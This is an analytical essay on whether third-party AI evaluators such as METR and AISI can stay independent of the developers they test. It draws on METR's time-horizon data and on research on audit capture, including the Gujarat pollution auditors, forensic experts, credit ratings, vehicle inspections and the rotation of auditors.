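Some of the clearest warnings about the chart come from METR's own staff. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. The interval was so wide partly because the model had solved most of the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original chart mostly took people eight hours or less.

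METR added some longer tasks in January. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 of the 33 models on the earlier chart, and these generally fell within the earlier margins of error. The new version uses Inspect, testing software developed by AISI, so a fault in Inspect could affect both organisations' results. METR lacks the capacity to test every model, so the chart has gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may skip some releases entirely.

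Outsiders have found further problems by reanalysing METR's data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that took people half an hour hardly more difficult than tasks that took two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly on short tasks and then slow down.

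ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human task times, which METR had treated as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

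Someone who wanted to influence METR's results could tilt the level of a model's horizon through technical choices that few readers would notice. The trend is harder to alter, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. To change it, someone would have to treat newer models differently from older ones, for instance through the choice of long tasks. ErnestScribbler pointed out that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that METR's public data could not rule out.

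METR published a larger update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models still did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. MIT Technology Review also said that people had often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complex.

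Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticised forecasts based on METR's chart. He extrapolated horizons from the chart, using another benchmark index, and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Everyday research is messier than a benchmark, so METR's measurements could be accurate and the forecasts still wrong. Naam's comparison depends on figures that the developers published about themselves, so preferring those figures to METR's would mean deferring to the companies that METR exists to check.

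### Whether readers actually defer

Maps of who tests frontier AI and who funds the testing do not record how much readers trust each evaluator, which determines the influence weights in DeGroot's model. An evaluator can be one of very few and still have little influence. For example, officials might ignore the only group able to test for some danger. Readers could also have fifty evaluators and all follow the same one. Similarly, ten groups with one donor might each advise different people.

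The Belfer Center study comes closer, because it looked for what people did after an evaluation. It identified 1,120 findings, of which 211 were adverse results about a particular model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard. It found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one case led to binding action. For 154 of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding.

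These numbers are evidence that officials and companies don't simply do whatever evaluators recommend. But they measure documented action, and people can adopt a judgment without leaving a record. A company may fix a fault quietly, and a minister may believe a report without having the power to act on it. The study also followed up only adverse findings. A developer trying to influence an evaluator would often want a reassuring finding, which usually leads to no action.

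To measure deference directly, researchers would need to know what readers believed before and after an evaluation, and what evidence they examined. They would also have to vary the evaluator's verdict while keeping the evidence the same. For example, they could randomly assign officials to two groups and give both the same test logs, with a reassuring summary for one group and an alarming summary for the other. Officials who formed their own view from the logs would reach similar conclusions in both groups, so any difference would measure how far they had relied on the summary. Repeating the experiment with the summaries attributed to different evaluators would show how much the officials trusted each one.

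Revisions to published scores offer an easier test. When METR re-estimated 14 models, its figures changed even though the models were the same. If forecasters changed their dated predictions in response, they must have been following METR's measurements.

None of the mapping studies measures this, but Cotra's post records her own beliefs before and after one of METR's estimates. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought that prediction much too conservative. But she works at METR, knew how it had produced the estimate, and wrote that she didn't take the exact number literally. She was weighing evidence more than deferring to METR, and readers who know less about its methods may respond quite differently.

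## Randomised experiments on auditors and expert judgment

We can know who pays an evaluator without knowing whether the money changes the evaluator's judgment. If a developer hires someone who then reports that its model is safe, the fee may have influenced the report, the developer may have picked an already sympathetic evaluator, or the model may really be safe. Experimenters can separate these explanations by randomly assigning who works for whom. The main experiments of this kind involved pollution auditors, forensic psychologists, accountants and student volunteers rather than AI evaluators.

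### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

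The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. A control group of 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the other 233, which had to accept the assignment. They paid these auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a small margin. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

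Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some of the control plants, which were still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% just below it, at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found that 59% exceeded the limit and only 19% were just below it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangements reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors working under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

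About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate is sensitive to a few extremely dirty control plants, and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

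Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits may therefore achieve little unless a regulator acts on them. The Belfer Center study found that binding action has been extremely rare in AI.

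### Which of the four measures worked

The researchers applied all four measures as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show how much random assignment, pooled payment, back-checks and accuracy pay each contributed to the improvement.

The measures probably also depended on one another. A plant that still chose its own auditor could have picked a lenient one even if the auditor's fee came from a pool. An auditor chosen by lot but paid too little to cover laboratory tests would still have had a reason to invent the figures. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on reporting as before, or accepted a bribe from the plant.

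There is some separate evidence for two of the measures, accuracy pay and back-checks. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported at the treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. But this was not a randomised comparison, and the researchers also randomly reassigned auditors at the start of that year. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently had a back-check at a control plant reported more accurately at other control plants, presumably because they realised that somebody might check those too. No similar evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or pooled payment.

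The researchers could, however, rule out that the scheme had simply attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution properly and did so when it was in their financial interest.

### Forensic experts working for opposite sides

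Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known their figures were false. An AI evaluator who is trying to be accurate may be at greater risk of a bias they do not notice. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, looked for such bias in 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered experts from 15 US states free training in two common tests if they agreed to return a few weeks later for paid work scoring sex offenders' files. A retired lawyer then met the experts for about 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. Both groups scored the same files, which came from old cases. Only four of the 108 experts guessed this.

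One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which the expert rates an offender on a list of psychopathic traits, for a total score out of 40. On each of the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offender about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations.

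The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would have produced a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. Some of the experts also scored a fourth offender, who had very few psychopathic traits. The researchers included this file to look for a floor effect, where scores near zero leave little room for the two sides to differ, and to some extent they found one.

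The gap was smaller on the second test, the Static-99, which estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* points out that the Static-99 is more structured and requires less subjective judgment. By analogy, a biased evaluator should be able to skew a computer-scored benchmark less than a red-teaming report. But a comparison of two tests is weak evidence for a general rule, and the evaluator still chooses the benchmark and describes the result.

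In real trials, lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, and experts have preferences of their own. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases. Murrie and colleagues removed this selection by assigning experts to sides at random, so the gap in their experiment must have come from what the experts believed about their employer. They did not separate the effect of the fee from the effect of what the lawyer said. They also had no neutral group, so the gap could reflect bias on one side or both.

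According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, not every expert was biased towards the side that retained them, but those who were biased were unlikely to suspect it. When the researchers sent participants their scores, most still thought other people were the vulnerable ones. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

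Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Participants imagined that they were working for the defence, for a party supporting the prosecution, or for the court. The three groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than the prosecution group did. Half the participants used a structured method, filling in a grid that compared each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. This made no significant difference to the ratings or to how participants selected evidence.

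Otzipka and Volbert also describe an earlier experiment in which letters from the defence or the prosecution produced a bias, and another in which similar letters did not. So hiring an expert does not always bias the verdict. In AI evaluation, a biased choice of evidence could matter even when the verdict is sound, because journalists and officials often repeat the examples a report puts first.

### Private beliefs

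An expert who gives a slanted opinion may believe it or may just be pleasing the client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to distinguish the two in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They began with 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, who each read five cases in which a company proposed a debatable way of presenting its accounts. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group. The first group's own figures for the accounts also favoured the company more, but that difference was not statistically significant.

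In a second experiment, 112 members of the public took part in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. The buyer and seller were negotiating the sale of a company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents realised their role had affected their valuations, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

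Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the prospect of more work if the client was pleased. These payment schemes made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment, all the agents received a flat fee, and whether they had chatted with their clients or never met them made no significant difference. But each experiment had only 56 agents divided among six conditions, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect of money or friendship. The experiments do show that working for one side can bias an adviser's private beliefs even when the adviser gains nothing from the bias.

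Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. They call the process by which this happens "moral seduction".

These findings are compatible with those from Gujarat, where accuracy pay appeared to work. An auditor who has skipped a measurement knows it and can start taking it, while agents who believe their own valuations do not know what to correct. (Every agent was eligible for the accuracy bonus, so the experiments cannot show whether it reduced the bias.) Paying AI evaluators for accuracy might therefore deter them from skipping steps without doing much about sincere misjudgments. Changing whom the evaluator works for would probably do more to reduce those.

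### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is an easy remedy to adopt, and some AI evaluators, including METR, already use it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse.

They asked 147 students to take part in a guessing game with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from a distance. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some of the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict of interest saw a prominent note about it beneath the advice. Cain gives the full results in a doctoral dissertation:

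| What the adviser earned more for | Average amount by which advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice slightly more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more either because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning or because they expected estimators to discount their advice. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. Another flaw was that most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. This may be why the undisclosed conflict did not make estimators less accurate.

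Students who had never met and could earn immediate cash by misleading each other may also have behaved worse than professionals with reputations to protect. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) made the game more like financial advice. Its 202 students played in pairs, one as adviser and the other as investor. The adviser knew that a hidden number lay between 26 and 50, so the honest suggestion was 38, but the adviser earned more if the investor guessed high. The investor could refuse to invest, which lost the adviser the bonus. Some investors could also pay a small sum to have the adviser fined if the advice turned out to be bad.

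Without disclosure, the advisers' suggestions were an average of 20 points away from 38, whether or not fines were available. With disclosure alone they were 15 points away, which was not a significant change. With both disclosure and fines they were 10 points away, and the investors' guesses were also more accurate. Disclosure did not make the advisers more biased, but it clearly helped only when combined with fines. Church and Kuang acknowledge that the threat of fines was stronger than it would usually be in real life, where it can be hard to tell bad advice from bad luck.

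Other research also suggests that disclosure works better in some settings than others. Robertson, a law professor, found that disclosure helps laypeople if they can also consult an unbiased adviser. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of US laws on disclosing drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies began paying larger sums to fewer doctors.

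Disclosure seems most useful to people who can act on it. An investor who learns that a developer paid for a reassuring evaluation can invest elsewhere. But a regulator with no other evaluation of the model and only a few days before its release can do little except guess how much to discount the report.

### Applying the measures to AI evaluation

Random assignment was easier in Gujarat than it would be for AI because there were more auditors to choose from. In the first year, 42 firms were working there, all certified to do the same kind of audit. Only three outside groups tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability. A lottery could still help with so few. If one of the three were lenient, a developer with a free choice could hire it every time, whereas a lottery would select it a third of the time. But each of the three would expect to assess the same developer again before long, and the developer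 could try to win over all of them. A lottery would not help with a risk that only one group knows how to test.

Plants in the experiment also had to accept the auditor they were given, and a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure. Assigning evaluators at random would not by itself prevent an AI developer from giving a strict evaluator a filtered model and too little time to test it.

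Back-checks would be even harder. The Gujarat auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, by the same standard procedures, and compared them with legal limits. AISI, CAISI and Irregular used different tests on GPT-5.5, so a disagreement between them would not show that any of them was biased. Even if they used the same test, their results would vary by chance. If two honest evaluators each gave a model ten attempts at a task it completes 30% of the time, their success counts would differ by three or more about 22% of the time. Duflo and colleagues could average out such noise over more than a thousand paired readings. Evaluators of frontier models publish far fewer results, and tests such as AISI's simulated network attack are expensive to repeat.

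Without an agreed measure, paying for accuracy could also backfire. The Gujarat scheme treated the back-check as correct, which was reasonable for waste water. If AI evaluators earned more for matching a second evaluator who had missed a dangerous capability, they would have a financial reason not to report it either.

A second group could re-mark a random sample of the saved logs, which would cost less than running the model again. This back-check could expose biased marking or a misleading summary, but it would not reveal that the first evaluator had chosen tests that were too easy.

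Pooled payment would be easier to adopt because it needs neither a large number of evaluators nor an agreed measure. But the flat fees in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments did not remove the bias, because the agents still had a client. Pooling would probably do little good if the developers paying into the pool still chose the evaluators, set their tasks and received the first draft. The pool's manager would need to take over those roles, and would then have influence over every evaluator it paid.

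## Natural experiments on rotation and competition among evaluators

The Gujarat team assigned evaluators at random, but researchers usually cannot. Instead, they look for natural experiments, in which a rule, a staff rota or an accident of geography changes who evaluates whom for reasons that have little to do with the result. These studies cover many more cases than laboratory experiments do, and the evaluators are professionals doing their ordinary work. However, something else may have differed between the cases, so each result has at least one rival explanation. Researchers have used natural experiments to study two common proposals for protecting evaluators, replacing them regularly and having more of them.

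### Inspectors who return to the same site

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, blocked fire exits or underpaid staff. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations (about 0.3 fewer per audit) if one of their members had audited the factory before, and 8% fewer if the supplier or its agent paid for the audit instead of the brand.

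Factories evidently fix some problems between audits, since second audits found nearly one violation fewer than first audits, and third audits found another 1.3 fewer. The 4% is in addition to this improvement, because Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself and allowed for the number of earlier audits. The auditing company told them that it staffed teams according to language skills, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it had no apparent reason to send returning auditors to the factories that were improving fastest. The researchers still could not rule out some unmeasured difference, and a returning auditor may sometimes be right to ignore a violation that a newcomer would record.

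The effect is also small. Each extra training course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two extra courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor.

A low count of violations can mean a safe factory or a lax inspector. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) looked instead at product recalls after inspections, using seven years of visits by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to medical device plants. Compared with the recall rate after an investigator's first visit to a plant, the rate was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third. Plants that did well in an inspection generally had fewer recalls afterwards, but this relationship became unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant.

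The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, which covers 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls, gives some evidence that the FDA did not send the same people back to the most troubled plants. A plant's previous inspection result did not predict how much experience its next investigator had at that site. The same was true of routine inspections alone. Investigators did build up more experience at plants making the kinds of device that need the FDA's strictest approval. The analysis adjusted for device type, though perhaps not perfectly.

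The appendix also separates 1,147 consecutive repeat visits from 423 visits by investigators who returned after a colleague had inspected the plant. It estimates that each consecutive visit was associated with a recall rate about 22% higher, and each return after a gap with a rate about 40% lower. This pattern doesn't fit well with another explanation for the extra recalls, that investigators who know a plant well find more defects, which would make the recalls a good sign. An investigator's knowledge of the plant should have prompted more recalls in both cases.

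If this result is right, it may be enough for evaluators to take turns. That would suit AI, where there are too few evaluators to drop any. If AISI, CAISI and Irregular took turns leading the hacking tests on one developer's successive models, none would lead twice in a row, and each could keep what it had learned about the developer's systems. But the result needs caution because it comes from a supplementary analysis of a fairly small number of visits. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) claims that rotating investigators would prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20% of the total. That claim also needs caution, because INFORMS publishes the journal in which the study appeared, and the figure assumes that repeat visits cause the recalls.

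### Replacing the whole audit firm

The factory auditors and FDA investigators changed while their employers stayed the same. Replacing an entire organisation is more disruptive, since the new one may know nothing about the client. Financial regulators disagree about whether such a change is worthwhile. According to *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, the EU has required banks, insurers and large listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 2016. Lennox (2014) explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation* that American law requires only the lead and reviewing partners to change, at least every five years.

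Italy has the longest record of compulsory audit firm rotation. It introduced the rule in 1975, and the rule took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. A company appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so after nine years the company had to hire another firm.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, asked whether auditors behave differently in their last three years, when they have no reappointment to lose and a competitor will soon see their work. They could not observe audit quality directly, so they measured how cautiously companies reported their profits. Working capital is roughly a company's stock plus the money its customers owe it, minus its unpaid bills, and overstating it inflates profit. If WC is working capital, S is sales and t is the year, the abnormal part is:

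abnormal working capital = WC_t − (WC_{t−1} / S_{t−1}) × S_t

For example, a company with working capital of 20 on sales of 100 should need about 22 when its sales reach 110. If it reports 25, the abnormal part is 3, or 2.7% of sales.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta studied 1,184 sets of annual accounts from 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. They found that abnormal working capital was, on average, lower by 1.2% of sales in an auditor's third term than in its first. They concluded that auditors become stricter once they can no longer be reappointed.

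The main rival explanation is that auditors improve as they get to know a client. Steady learning should have produced some improvement between the first and second terms, but in a simple comparison of averages, those terms did not differ significantly and most of the change came in the third. This slightly favours the researchers' explanation. However, every company in the sample was subject to the rotation rule, so the study had no comparison group of auditors who gained experience without facing a final term. The study also assumes that more cautious accounts are better.

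Two other findings from Italy suggest that audits are weaker in the first years of an engagement. The earlier version of the paper cites data showing that 58% of disciplinary actions against Italian audit partners concerned the first three years of an engagement, while only 39% of the accounts in its own sample came from those years. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new audit firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less, though they more than recovered the discount through later fees. Even so, the quality of the audited profits was lower in the first three years than later on. Departing firms did not neglect their work, but they charged 7% more than normal in their final year. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation.

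Both Italian studies found that audits were worst in a new auditor's early years, but they explain the later improvement differently. One attributes it to the auditor's growing experience, which is lost at rotation, and the other to the approaching end of the appointment, which the rotation rule imposes. Only a comparison with similar companies not subject to the rule could settle this.

Evidence from other countries does not settle it either. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports a study of 3,465 companies by Singer and Zhang, who found that errors in published accounts lasted 18% longer after ten years with one audit firm than after one year. Staying beyond ten years made no further difference. Companies that keep their auditors may also have more complicated accounts, in which errors take longer to find. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and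 Tenure*, studied American partners from 2008 to 2014. On average, they found no decline in audit quality as a partner's tenure lengthened, and little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. They also found that firms prepared for the change by having the next partner shadow the current one, which preserves knowledge of the client but may also pass on the old partner's assumptions.

For AI, rotating the people on an evaluation team looks safer than replacing the whole organisation. A new organisation would have to learn the developer's internal tools and negotiate access to them, which could take up much of the few days available before a release. But developers replace their models so often that some of the departing evaluator's knowledge would soon be out of date.

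Rotation also does little to change who chooses the evaluator. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent false reports, because each plant chose its next auditor. Every required change gives a developer another chance to look for a lenient evaluator.

### Competition for drivers

Using several evaluators to reduce the risk of capture can go wrong when they compete for customers, as vehicle inspections show. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Most of them also repaired cars, which was worth far more than the test fee. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year.

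Inspection stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars passed, each extra rival led a station to pass roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

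The researchers did not retest any cars, so they had to infer leniency from the pass rates. Pass rates could also have been higher in busy districts because cars there were in better condition, or because mechanics there learned legitimate repairs from one another. Bennett and colleagues tested such explanations and found three results that better cars or better mechanics would not easily explain together. Organisations such as police forces and universities ran their own stations, which had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when other stations were close by. Competition had almost no effect on cars built from 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules made a common form of cheating harder. It also had no effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to shop around.

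New stations responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established stations did. The new stations had few regular customers and could not attract any by charging less. An AI evaluation company trying to win its first contracts from developers might face similar pressure.

The New York effect is small, but this may be because most stations there already faced competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many inspection companies operate in each area. It uses more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to compare pass rates before and after the government admitted another company. Pass rates at the existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions test alone, they rose from 90% to about 95%, so these companies rejected about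 half as many polluting vehicles as before. The effect was largest in areas that previously had only one company.

When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they too found almost no effect. They also found that air pollution rose by about 20% in areas that a new company entered, which suggests that the extra vehicles really were dirty.

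The weak point is that the government mostly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing. More traffic could account for some of the pollution, though it would not obviously make old vehicles more likely to pass. Pass rates also began to rise at least six months before the new company opened. Barahona and colleagues think existing companies, which knew about the change a year ahead, were already building a reputation for easy passes. But the early rise could also mean something else in those areas had changed.

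In its number of evaluators, frontier AI evaluation looks more like a small Chilean town than New York City. If developers chose among evaluators, the arrival of a second or third qualified firm for some type of test could therefore matter a great deal. However, AI evaluations have more readers than smog-check certificates, and some would notice obvious leniency, whereas drivers rarely care whether their own certificate is accurate.

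### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Credit-rating agencies are a closer parallel, because investors and regulators rely on their judgments much as others rely on AI evaluators. An agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the main agencies' ratings by subscription. The agencies then moved to the issuer-pays system, in which the company selling the bond pays for its rating. This company prefers a high grade and can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

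*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, as Moody's already did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The gap closed after 1974 because Standard & Poor's ratings rose. The timing is consistent with the change in who paid causing the rise, though Standard & Poor's might have relaxed its criteria then for some other reason.

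Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the later growth of a third agency, Fitch. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary, Fitch's entry led to higher ratings, which gave the market less accurate information. This loss of accuracy suggests that ratings didn't rise just because Fitch grew fastest in industries where borrowers were becoming safer, since deserved increases should not have made ratings less accurate.

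The dangers became plain in 2008. Banks had bundled thousands of home loans into complicated securities, and the rating agencies, which competed for the fees, gave many of them the top grade. Pension funds and banks bought these securities largely because of the ratings. When American house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and the securities lost much of their value, which helped cause several large financial institutions to fail. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

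Payment by issuers was probably only part of the cause. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. Because all three agencies made it, having three of them offered less protection than one would expect.

### Anonymous judges in figure skating

Evaluators might resist pressure better if nobody knew what each of them had decided. The International Skating Union tried this after the 2002 Winter Olympics, where a French judge said, and later denied, that her national federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair. The Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It hoped to prevent judges from trading votes, since neither side of a bargain could easily check whether the other had kept it.

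In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Eric Zitzewitz (2014) measured how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country sat on the panel, because he could no longer identify individual biased judges. This advantage includes both that judge's favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from others. It increased slightly after judging became anonymous. Anonymity had made it harder for journalists and the public to catch a biased judge, and apparently did not reduce vote trading enough to compensate.

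However, in the same reforms, the skating authorities also replaced marks out of six with points for each part of a performance. This new scoring system might have given judges more ways to favour a compatriot, so anonymity may not have caused the increase. The evidence that anonymity failed to solve the problem is stronger than the evidence that it made things worse.

AI evaluators could keep test questions secret from developers while still publishing who reached each verdict. Hiding the evaluators' names would protect them only if the developer could not work out who they were. A developer that has given three organisations access could probably work this out, so hiding the names would leave the public knowing less than the developer.

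### When more evaluators help

Whether extra evaluators help depends largely on who chooses among them. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 10% chance of being lenient enough to approve an unsafe model, and the developer knows which ones are lenient. The table gives the chance that the unsafe model is approved under three arrangements.

| Evaluators available | Developer chooses one | Regulator chooses one by lot | All report and the majority decides |
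|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 10% | 0.1% |

The developer needs only one lenient evaluator, so each evaluator added improves its chances. This is a yes-or-no version of ratings shopping. A lottery removes that advantage but does not make the result safer, while a majority vote makes approval much less likely. The first column is probably too optimistic because it leaves out the possibility that evaluators become more lenient to win work, as the vehicle inspectors seem to have done.

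None of the natural experiments varied both the number of evaluators and the way they were chosen, so this distinction rests on comparisons between different settings. The closest to a direct test is still Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), Zitzewitz found that biased judges were more likely to be picked for the Olympics in figure skating, where national federations chose them, and less likely in ski jumping, where the international federation did. The two sports differ in other ways, including how subjective the scoring is, but the pattern is what we would expect if federations select judges who score the way they want.

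Taking away the evaluated party's choice of evaluator may not be enough if its money still reaches the evaluator. In the factory audits, the brands nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, and the same auditing company did the work regardless of who paid. Its teams still recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid. The figure skating judges all reported scores, but they could still trade votes. A panel of AI evaluators could fail in the same way if its members depended on one another for access or future work.

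The majority column also holds only if every verdict reaches the reader. OpenAI did include all three outside groups' findings on GPT-5.5, but in its own system card. If a developer can leave out an unwelcome verdict, it can choose which evaluators' verdicts readers see, even when every evaluator on the panel reports.

Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area's inspections to a single company, which would have no rival to lose drivers to. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do this. The case for it is weaker in AI because, although a monopoly evaluator would face no competitive pressure, a developer would have only one organisation to win over.

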